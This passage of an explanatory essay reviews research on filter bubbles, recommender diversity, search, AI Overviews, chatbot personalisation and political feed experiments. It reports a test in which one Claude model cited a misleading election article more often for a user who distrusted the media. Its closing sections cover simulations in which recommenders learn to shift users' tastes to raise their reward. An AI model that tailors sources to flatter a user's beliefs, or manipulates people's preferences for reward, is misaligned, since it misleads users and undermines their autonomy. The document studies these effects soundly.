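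However, "novel" is a weak standard here. People had clicked an average of 12.5 articles in the previous month, so somebody who had read about cookery for years, but not in that month, would count as discovering it. People also read articles differently from how they watch series. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with WeChat's business group.

### People who stream and people who don't

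Streaming may change people's choices by giving them a larger catalogue as well as by recommending titles from it. *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities* (Coavoux and Aussant, 2025) used a 2018 French survey to compare people who used streaming platforms with similar people who did not. Users had more varied tastes in music, films and television series, and consumed more foreign works. The difference was much larger for series than for music or films.

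*Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities* measures variety by counting the genres that people said they consumed. These survey answers cover what people watch and hear across all sources, unlike any single company's log. But the count treats somebody who saw one documentary last year the same as somebody who watches one every night, so a person could spend far more time on one genre without changing the count.

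People who sign up for a streaming service may already be more curious than those who don't. Coavoux and Aussant tried to make the groups comparable by matching them on characteristics such as how often they listened to music at age 12 and whether they used digital tools for amateur activities. Matching can't remove differences that the survey didn't record, so the result is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment would be.

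It also concerns platforms as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a French viewer who takes up Korean drama does so because of the catalogue, the subscription price or the recommender. Coavoux and Aussant suggest that the effect may come mainly from changes in the market, such as which works become available, rather than from how people experience the platforms. They add that platforms widened the social gap in how varied people's consumption is. Average variety can therefore increase along with inequality in a country where wide-ranging taste is a mark of upper-middle-class status.

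The Marketing Science Institute, an American research organisation, describes a different pattern in music. Its summary *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?* reports that streaming widens people's listening and appears to make listeners more alike, while leaving aggregate diversity largely unchanged. This matches the case of the four specialists who start watching everything. Even if aggregate diversity holds steady, an artist whom the services don't promote may lose out.

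### Why the findings disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study used as its baseline.

| Study | Compared with | One person's choices | Everyone's choices together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | Popular podcasts | Fewer categories | Less concentrated |
| Aridor and colleagues | An older personalised system | More titles | Slightly less concentrated |
| Zielnicki and colleagues | Popular titles for everyone | Not measured | Much less concentrated |
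| Huang and colleagues | Articles from friends | More new subjects | Not measured |
| Coavoux and Aussant | Not using streaming platforms | More genres | Not measured |

A list of hits may contain a comedy, a crime series and a political programme, while a personalised page concentrates on whichever of these kinds a person likes best. A recommender can therefore give each person a narrower choice than the list does, while spreading viewers' attention over more of the catalogue.

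Holtz and colleagues contrast their findings with Lee and Hosanagar's 2019 field experiment on sales, in which introducing a recommender maintained or raised individual diversity but reduced aggregate diversity. That experiment compared the recommender with no recommender, rather than with a list of popular items. It also measured variety by product, while the main Spotify measures used podcast categories. A customer who buys three different crime novels instead of one adds variety by product but not by category, so the two experiments' results could differ even if people had responded in the same way.

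The age of the technology probably matters too. A system that learns little from each play has to fall back on hits, while a better one can match people with less popular titles. Aridor and colleagues therefore argue that whether recommenders concentrate consumption can change as the technology develops. Their explanation is plausible for Netflix, with its large audience and relatively small catalogue, but a new service has less data, and a music service has millions of songs that hardly anyone plays. Better predictions also don't guarantee more variety for each person, because a system that identifies somebody's favourite genre more precisely may offer more of it.

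None of the experiments lasted long enough to rule out a slow narrowing. Two ran for two weeks and the Netflix one for 60 days, whereas critics worry about habits that form over years. The Spotify experiment tested personalisation without a feedback loop, because Spotify chose each person's ten podcasts from data collected beforehand and never updated them. Netflix's systems do learn from viewing, but both groups had such a system, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the loop.

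A stronger test would randomly assign new members to the usual recommender, one that doesn't learn from their responses, or a page that isn't personalised, for several years. Researchers would compare the range of genres each person watched and what they watched on other services. Judging by Netflix's engagement figures, members without personalisation would probably watch less and some might cancel, which may be why no company is keen to run such a test.

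## Search results, news and political content

A person who watches only comedies has little effect on others, but a person who sees a narrow range of political information can affect others if, as Sunstein argued, a democracy needs voters to encounter facts and arguments they did not choose. Researchers studying search engines and social feeds have therefore measured political slant and the reliability of sources instead of genre. Some have also surveyed people's opinions, which none of the streaming experiments did.

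### How auditors test a search engine

Pariser's two friends may have got different results for "BP" because Google had profiled them, but they may also have searched at different moments, or Google may have been testing new software on one of them. To rule out these other explanations, auditors send the same query at the same time from accounts that differ in only one respect, such as browsing history. They also run identical control accounts to measure how much results vary by chance. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) cites an audit by Hannak and colleagues (2013) as an example of this method.

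Suppose two identical accounts get lists that differ in one result out of ten, while an account with a long history of visits to conservative sites gets a list that differs from theirs in three. The history can explain only about two of those differences, since identical accounts also differ by one. Without the identical accounts for comparison, an auditor would have attributed all three to the history.

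Hannak and colleagues found relatively little personalisation, but their audit describes Google as it was more than a decade ago. Audits with invented accounts also don't capture how real people choose their own queries.

### What Google showed and what people chose

In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) studied Google searches during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. Volunteers answered a survey and installed a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens. The researchers also recorded which results people opened and which sites they visited, however they reached them. The published analysis covers 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University.

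The researchers gave each news site a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. An earlier version of the paper, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, had slightly larger samples and gives the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat:

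| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Opened from Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

On this scale, the 2020 gap in what Google showed people was close to the distance between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The gap in what people visited by any route was as wide as the distance between Fox News and Breitbart, a site further to the right. People therefore chose more partisan sites than Google showed them.

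Google may not have caused even the small gap in exposure. Strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning results than independents in 2020, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the wording of the queries. Someone who searches for "proof of election fraud" will get different pages from someone who searches for "how votes are counted", even if the search engine has no data on either of them.

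Unreliable news was rare, with about 2 per cent of results pages containing an unreliable site in 2018 and 0.7 per cent in 2020. In both years, about 12 per cent of participants accounted for 90 per cent of all engagement with such sites. Exposure on Google was less concentrated, with 25 to 31 per cent of participants accounting for 90 per cent of it, so Google showed some unreliable news to people who rarely visited such sites. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said in Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* that the findings don't "let platforms like Google off the hook".

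The study is good evidence against a partisan filter bubble in Google's results at the time. However, it scored whole sites, so it could not detect Google sending two readers to opposing articles in the same newspaper. It also measured only the slant and reliability of sites, so it could miss a difference like the one in Pariser's BP example.

### Answers written by AI

Google now places an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above some of its results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7 per cent of them, but for 64.7 per cent of those phrased as questions. Overviews appeared for only 7.5 per cent of political searches, which fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics.

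By contrast, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports Overviews for 93.8 per cent of searches about politicians. The two studies used different queries, and Google may also have changed its rules between them. Whether a voter sees an AI-written answer seems to depend heavily on how they word the question.

Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in Overviews had an average credibility of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same pages. Nearly 30 per cent of the cited sites did not appear among those ordinary results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* reports that, for political queries, 11.4 per cent of the sources in Overviews had questionable credibility ratings, compared with 10.6 per cent in traditional search, though only about half of the sources had ratings. Both findings can be true, since a list can have a higher average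 credibility and still include slightly more questionable sources.

Overviews that cited good sources did not always summarise them faithfully. Xu and colleagues split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages cited for it. They could not find support for 7 per cent of the claims, and another 4 per cent contradicted a source or relied on sources that disagreed with one another.

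Overviews also drew on a wider spread of sites. The five most common sites supplied 20 per cent of their citations, compared with 47 per cent of the links in the ordinary results. But people who read a summary may not visit any of the sites. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent. Overviews may therefore draw on a wider range of sources while people read fewer of them for themselves.

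Xu and colleagues started every search with a fresh browser profile, so Google had no browsing history to work from and their results don't measure personalisation.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

Chatbots can remember facts about a user from earlier conversations, which gives them much more to personalise with than a short query does. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested this with three new ChatGPT accounts. They gave ChatGPT typical Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party, and then asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more often with the Republican persona, and "democracy" and "global" more often with the Democratic one. A chatbot's wording also varies by chance, and such a small qualitative study can't show how large the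 political effect is.

Hagar ran a much larger test, in which six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 midterm elections. The search software always returned the same ten results for a given question. Nine came from publishers evenly divided between left, centre and right, and the tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. For each model and question, Hagar varied only a short note about the user, and repeated every combination ten times, for 3,000 trials in all.

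| Note about the user | What Hagar measured | Change from no note |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a named left-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +33 points |
| Likes a named centrist publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +33 points |
| Likes a named right-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +39 points |
| Is a Republican | Partisan balance of first three citations | +0.125 |
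| Is a Democrat | Partisan balance of first three citations | −0.035 |
| Distrusts the mainstream media | Partisan balance of first three citations | +0.123 |
| Distrusts the mainstream media | Cites the misleading article anywhere | +6.3 points |

The points are percentage points. The balance runs from −1 (all citations lean left) to 1 (all lean right). The shift for Republicans is equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. The shift for Democrats may be due to chance. A note that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect.

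Without any note, all six models leaned left by 0.10 to 0.36, so the Republican note moved the average answer closer to an even balance. But it also meant that Republicans and other users would see different sources.

The note about distrust, which also mentioned that the user was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, had a more worrying result. With it, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 54 per cent of answers, up from 24 per cent, though a citation isn't necessarily an endorsement. The change for the other two Claude models was within the range of chance, and the three OpenAI models never cited the misleading articles.

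Hagar used his own software, so the experiment can't show how often a commercial chatbot would store such a note or apply it to a question about an election. Nobody read the answers, so they provide no evidence about opinions either. But they show that a remembered sentence is enough to change what a model cites. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues would call some of that change self-selected, since a person who says they like a newspaper may be glad to see it cited. It is less clear that somebody who mentions their party is asking for different sources.

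### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier audits of YouTube's recommendations that reached conflicting conclusions. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that the site directed right-wing users to extreme videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that recommendations soon stopped reflecting an account's extremist history if the account switched to moderate videos. Neither audit could test whether recommendations changed people's opinions, because both used automated accounts.

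Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations on gun control or the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 Americans across four experiments. In the first three, participants began with an assigned video and then chose each later one from four recommendations, for up to five videos in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side. In all, the researchers manipulated more than 130,000 recommendations.

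The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals who received them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals who received balanced recommendations. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 points less often than conservatives who received balanced ones. Random choices would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so liberals resisted the slant a little and conservatives roughly followed it.

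Opinions hardly changed. The researchers scored attitudes from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect changes as small as 0.02 to 0.04, but nearly all the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

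This is less surprising given that a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices is only a quarter to a half of one video per person. The experiments therefore tested whether a slightly different mix of videos, over a session averaging 23 minutes, changes views on a familiar issue.

The survey could detect persuasion. Moderates shown slanted recommendations ended up more conservative if they started with a conservative video than if they started with a liberal one, but the starting video made no discernible difference for moderates shown balanced recommendations. Slanted recommendations may therefore prolong the influence of the first video a person sees, although the researchers found little effect when they compared slanted with balanced recommendations directly.

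The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" effect by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on their opinions. On YouTube itself, the researchers found that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

None of the recommendations drew on a person's own history, so the experiments left out the feedback loop that critics worry about. Liu and colleagues also say they can't rule out effects that build up over years or that occur only in a small, susceptible group. But their results are strong evidence against the claim that a short run of one-sided recommendations radicalises most viewers.

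### Switching a feed's ranking off, and on

The best-known experiments on real feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram around the American election of 2020. Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, moved some users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. This substantially changed the political content users saw, and they spent less time on the services, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the number of posts from like-minded sources and also found no measurable change in attitudes, as *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes.

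Critics argue that Meta's emergency measures against election misinformation made its ranked feed unusually mild during these experiments, which would have hidden the feed's normal effect. Participants had also used ranked feeds for years, so any lasting effect might have happened long before the researchers switched the ranking off.

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first feed of posts from accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users without X's involvement, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the newest-first feed beforehand, so the experiment could compare switching the ranking on with switching it off.

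The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Switching the ranking on | Switching the ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
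| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Apart from the last row, switching the ranking on had a statistically significant effect on every measure, and switching it off had none. About 25 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed found the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the newest-first feed.

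A browser extension recorded what some participants saw. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists (27 per cent instead of 22) and fewer by news organisations (11 per cent instead of 27). Conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent of the feed, while liberal posts rose from 32 to 33 per cent.

Among the political posts that Democrats saw, the conservative share was 9.3 per cent in the ranked feed and 5.4 per cent in the newest-first one, so ranking showed them more of the other side. Ranking pushed both parties' feeds in the same direction, which does not quite match Pariser's filter bubble, where each side is enclosed in its own views. For posts by activists, however, ranking favoured people's own side more strongly. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) mentions similar evidence from other years, including Twitter's own finding that its algorithm amplified the mainstream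 right more than the left in six of seven countries.

### Why switching it off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Among those who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7 per cent followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers had identified, compared with 8 per cent of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. People who switched the ranking off kept following the same accounts.

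Suppose a user found a conservative activist through the ranked feed in 2019 and has followed them ever since. If researchers move the user to a newest-first feed in 2023, the user still sees the activist's posts. The researchers are then comparing two groups who have already discovered the same kinds of accounts, and they find little difference between the groups' opinions.

The researchers checked this by working out what people's newest-first feeds contained, or would have contained, at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the ranking on than for those who had not, an increase of 60 per cent. The ranking would therefore have continued to affect what they saw even after they turned it off.

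This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not prove it. People who had chosen a newest-first feed before the study may differ from everyone else in ways that affect how they respond. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality. To test the explanation directly, researchers could also remove the accounts that people had found through the ranked feed and check whether their opinions moved back.

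The estimates for switching on the algorithmic feed come from about 1,200 people, and the effects appear mainly among Republicans and independents. The study also took place on X in the summer of 2023, when the platform promoted conservative posts. Another platform, or X under different settings, might move opinions the other way or not at all.

### Hostile posts and hostile feelings

Experiments can change affective polarisation if they target particular kinds of posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or opposition to democracy, and a browser extension moved them up or down the feed. This shifted users' feelings about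 the other party by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale, making them warmer when they saw fewer of these posts and colder when they saw more. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the researchers compared this shift to about three years of the usual change in the United States.

Gauthier and colleagues changed the whole feed at once, which may explain why they found no such effect. The ranked feed had more activists but also more entertainment, and these could have affected people's feelings in different ways. Together, the two experiments suggest that the tone of political posts may affect hostility more than whether a feed is personalised.

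Ranking for engagement can also show people material they dislike, as the comparison of Twitter's feed with users' stated preferences found. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 Americans in which X showed more ragebait (posts that provoke anger) to people who said they were Democrats. A feed full of infuriating opponents is a problem, but it is nearly the opposite of a filter bubble, in which people see only views they agree with.

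### What a survey can say about cause

For *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026) surveyed 451 Romanian Facebook users before a 2025 election. Respondents rated statements about their awareness of the algorithm, the variety of their sources, how far their feed reinforced their beliefs, and how they interacted with posts. Those who reported more awareness of the algorithm also tended to report more reinforcement of their beliefs, with a correlation of 0.38. The researchers conclude that awareness does not protect people and that platform design plays a decisive role.

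The first conclusion is reasonable as a warning against relying on media literacy alone, but the survey can't support the second. It measured people's beliefs about their feeds only once, and didn't measure what the feeds contained. Facebook may have made some people's feeds one-sided, or people who like one-sided posts may have trained Facebook to supply them. Either would produce the same answers, as might a habit of agreeing with survey statements. The sample was also far from representative, since only 451 of the 6,625 people who opened the survey finished it.

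The abstract describes the largest group as young people with high awareness and strong confirmation bias, but the figures in the paper suggest that this group was much smaller. Its members scored between 1.3 and 2 standard deviations above average on all four scales, which is possible only for a minority. The smallest of the three groups made up about 7 per cent of the sample.

### How ranking changes what people publish

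Experiments on individual users cannot measure how ranking might change the supply of posts, even with better samples. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking gives some messages a large audience and writers learn what works. This gradually changes the supply of posts for everybody, including people who never use a ranked feed.

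Suppose that hostile posts once made up 10 per cent of political posts, and that years of ranking have led writers to raise this to 20 per cent. Researchers now move half of their participants to a newest-first feed. That feed is 20 per cent hostile, while the ranked feed is 22 per cent hostile because it also favours such posts. The researchers correctly find that ranking adds 2 percentage points for the individual user. They miss the 10 points that ranking added by changing what writers post, because both groups read posts by the same writers.

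Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their study, which treated the supply of YouTube videos as fixed. The argument also applies to search. If AI Overviews keep readers from visiting the sites they summarise, those sites lose advertising revenue and may publish less. Xu and colleagues mention The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell by 90 per cent following the introduction of Overviews.

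Clementson's article is a commentary, so it gives a reason to look for this effect but does not measure it. Hostile political writing also has other causes, such as election campaigns and partisan television. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities of writers and readers, then compare what the writers produce. Even a large effect would not be a filter bubble, because a change in what writers produce reaches everyone and could make people's feeds more alike.

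### Exposure, behaviour and opinion

The case that ordinary search results expose people to a partisan bubble is weak, and the small differences that Robertson and colleagues found are due in large part to what people type. That conclusion does not apply to chatbots with memory, which can cite different sources for different users who ask the same question. Social feeds clearly change the mix of political content people see, but on X, much of that change was a shift in the same political direction for everyone.

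The evidence that ranking changes behaviour is stronger. People watch more one-sided videos when a site offers more of them, and they follow accounts they discover through a ranked feed. But their own strong preferences also affect what they choose, and on Google they chose more partisan news than the search engine showed them. The new follows probably have the largest effect over time, because they keep shaping the feed after an experiment ends.

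Ranked feeds have changed political opinions in at least one case, but the effects are small and uneven. Seven weeks of X's ranked feed shifted attitudes on current issues by about an eighth of a standard deviation but did not change party loyalty. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and the imitation YouTube found little or no effect. A shift as large as the one on X could still matter in a close election if it reached enough voters. No experiment has yet followed people from their first day on a ranked feed for long enough to show whether such shifts fade or accumulate.

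## Whether recommendations change tastes, and when narrower tastes are a harm

The fifth step of the critics' argument is that tastes or beliefs follow consumption. It depends on a preference shift, which is a change in what a person likes. Researchers who study political feeds can ask people for their opinions before and after an experiment. Changes in film and music tastes are harder to study, because a service's log doesn't show whether people's choices changed because their tastes did or because the service showed them different items.

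### Telling a changed taste from a changed habit

Suppose a service shows one randomly chosen group of viewers mostly comedies for a year, and another group an even mix of comedies and documentaries. By the end of the year, the first group watches mostly comedies. To find out why, researchers could then show both groups the same evenly mixed page and follow their choices for some months.

| What the year of comedies changed | What the first group does with the mixed page |
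|---|---|
| Only what was on the page | Chooses like the other group at once |
| Habit | Starts with comedies, then drifts back |
| Knowledge of what is available | Chooses like the other group after learning about the documentaries |
| Taste | Keeps choosing comedies, even when it knows the documentaries equally well |

Real results would be messier, since a habit that lasts long enough may become a taste.

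The Spotify podcast experiment came fairly close to this test. The differences between its groups soon faded, even for podcasts that people found through search or their own libraries. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that short exposure to personalised recommendations did not change what people looked for. But by then podcasts were less prominent on everyone's home page, so people listened to them less and a lasting difference would have been harder to detect.

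Recommendations can also change what people know about an item. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran an experiment on MovieLens that randomly varied which films the site recommended to each member, and asked members what they expected of films they had not seen. Recommendations increased viewing by more than awareness of a film alone would have. They also changed members' expectations, especially of the films members were most unsure about, and those expectations helped to explain what members watched. A recommendation may therefore lead someone to watch a Western by convincing them it is good, without changing how much they like Westerns.

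A lasting difference in behaviour doesn't prove that tastes have changed. After the bedtime reminders on the Chinese video platform, people's behaviour differed for weeks, but Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender had learned about them. On X, people kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. A proper test therefore also has to reset the recommender and the list of followed accounts, or the old recommendations will keep affecting what people are shown.

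### Familiarity, habit, boredom and curiosity

Psychologists have found several ways in which exposure could change people's tastes, not all of which would narrow them. The best established is the mere-exposure effect, in which people like things more as they become familiar with them. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) cites research in which each additional exposure raised liking by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain was only 0.03 points.

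Liking does not keep rising at this rate, because people get bored. If it did, ten more exposures would raise it by two points and fifty would take it off the scale. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) describes liking for music as an inverted U that rises over the first few plays and falls with overexposure. Hedonic adaptation, the tendency of feelings to return to their usual level after a change, also works against a permanent shift.

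Habit depends on operant conditioning, in which a reward makes people more likely to repeat whatever they did just before it. Someone who has often found a funny video by opening an app may keep opening it after the videos stop being funny. The laboratory evidence for conditioning is harder to apply to recommender systems than the evidence for familiarity or adaptation.

Recommendations can also make people curious. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) followed 110 people for 12 weeks while they received recommendations of electronic music, a genre they had not known or liked particularly well. Diverse recommendations made them more open to the genre and curious about it, and weakened some of their stereotypes. This looks like a real change in attitude, and it broadened their tastes.

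### Why changing people could pay

Some researchers worry that training could produce a system that changes tastes because doing so raises its reward, without anybody at the company intending it. The argument has four premises:

1. Recommendations can change what people like.
2. Some tastes bring more engagement than others, because the service has more to offer people who have them or can predict their choices more easily.
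3. The reward covers a long enough period to include the benefit of changing somebody's taste.
4. The training method can discover which recommendations bring the change about.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a small simulation in which all four are true. The software makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing post, and earns one point per click. One simulated user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on either of the others. Each time she sees a right-wing post, her views harden, and her chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on evidence that seeing opposing views on social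 media can make people more polarised.

Suppose, for example, that the factor is always 1.1. A system that shows only left-wing posts gets an average of 30 × 0.4, or 12 clicks. A system that begins with seven right-wing posts gets only 0.7 clicks from those, but they raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to 75 per cent. The other 23 posts then bring 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. Starting with right-wing posts brings more clicks only if enough recommendations remain to make up for the clicks lost at first. With five recommendations left, one right-wing post followed by four left-wing ones would bring 1.86 clicks, compared with 2 from five left-wing posts.

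Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a system with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action. The system had no information about the user's views or the polarisation rule. With left-wing users, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing posts, and the second half showing them mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrist posts to centrists, whose tastes never changed in the simulation.

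They call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. The definition doesn't require harm, so a music service that plays someone a little jazz now because she will probably grow to love it would also count.

In the simulation, a crude policy that recommended posts at random for the first ten, then stuck to whichever source had earned the most clicks per post, did about as well as the trained system. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy when a safer one would have earned a similar reward. The result also suggests that the gain from manipulation was small. However, the comparison is imperfect because some of the ten random posts would also have hardened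 the user's views.

### Measuring and penalising the shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues asked whether a company could detect a recommender's effects on people's tastes before releasing it. They suggest training a model on past logs to predict how tastes would develop under the new recommender, then comparing the prediction with tastes that seem safe. These could be the person's original tastes, or those the person would have developed with random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

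They then add both reference points to the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(u_t\cdot x_t + \nu_1\,u_0\cdot x_t + \nu_2\,u^{\text{rnd}}_t\cdot x_t\right)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the person chooses at step *t*, and $u_t$ is their taste at that step. $u_0$ is their original taste, $u^{\text{rnd}}_t$ is their taste under random recommendations, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the weights on these two reference points. An item scores highest if the person likes it now and would also have liked it without the system's influence.

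In one simulation, users gradually adopted whatever tastes the recommendations made convenient, and users with some tastes chose more predictably than others. The table shows how the same choices score under three different tastes.

| System | Taste at the time | Original taste | Taste under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Rewarded for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
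| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement by moving users to tastes they had not originally held. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by 30 per cent, a large loss for a company that counts gains of a fraction of a per cent as successes. The method still worked when the researchers trained the system on a model of users learned from logs, without access to the users' true tastes.

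Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they acknowledge that real tastes are more complicated. The reference points are also debatable. Random recommendations influence people too, and penalising every departure from a person's original taste would discourage a system from helping them discover opera. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a looser rule that limits both how far a system may move a person's preferences in a single step and how far it may move them in total over a given period. This rule still needs a reference point for measuring the movement.

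*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of judging a system that can change the preferences people use to judge it. Each one either can permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, so there may be no general way to judge such systems.

### Whether the premises hold

The third premise fails for many systems in use. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), large platforms converged on signals such as viewing time, completion, shares and comments. A system that learns only from the response to each video can't learn that showing a dull video today would increase engagement next month. Using reinforcement learning doesn't by itself change this, since Kuaishou's version scores each proposed video separately. Netflix's rewards come closer to the premise because they favour plays that members tend to come back after.

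A short-term reward doesn't prevent preference shifts, however. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the system rewarded only for the next choice also changed people's tastes, though by less. The change was a side effect of showing people what they already preferred, not something the system was rewarded for.

The first premise is partly true, but the influence may be weak. Slanted recommendations on the imitation YouTube barely changed opinions, and people can resist influence when they notice it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing tastes, and cites surveys in which people say they choose strategically.

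The second premise is plausible, but it doesn't follow that narrow tastes are more profitable. On Spotify, the users who listened most narrowly were the most likely to leave. If narrow listening makes people leave, a system with a long-term reward would do better to broaden their tastes. That would still be influence, but in the opposite direction from the one critics fear.

Real tastes are also hard to observe. Carroll and colleagues have to assume a rule for how tastes lead to choices before they can infer tastes from choices. This is a bigger obstacle for researchers than for a recommender, which needs only the clicks.

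### Selection without planning

Even if every system optimises only for the next click, the process of choosing among systems may favour those that change people. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can improve its accuracy either by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It can do the latter by altering their interests or by driving the unpredictable ones away.

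They tested this first with a simple game. In each round, a learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on what it did in the previous round:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point now and takes away one point in the next round. A learner that considers only the current reward should therefore always defect, and ordinary learners did. In a recommender, cooperating would mean showing something that does worse today but makes the user easier to please tomorrow.

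The researchers then trained many such learners in parallel, periodically replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. None of the learners planned ahead, but those that happened to have cooperated earlier were now getting higher rewards, so they were less likely to be replaced. In large groups, cooperation often became common.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news service. Showing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Selection among 20 recommenders made predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, selection increased change only when accuracy was above about 60 per cent, and reduced it when accuracy was lower.

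Companies select among systems too. Netflix tested each of the improvements in its 2025 experiment individually, as Aridor and colleagues describe. If one version of a recommender happened to shift tastes in a way that increased viewing, it would do better in an A/B test, and the company would keep it. The effect would have to appear before the test ended, so this selection can't favour changes that take years to increase viewing. The effect would also have to be large enough to distinguish from other reasons why one version does better.

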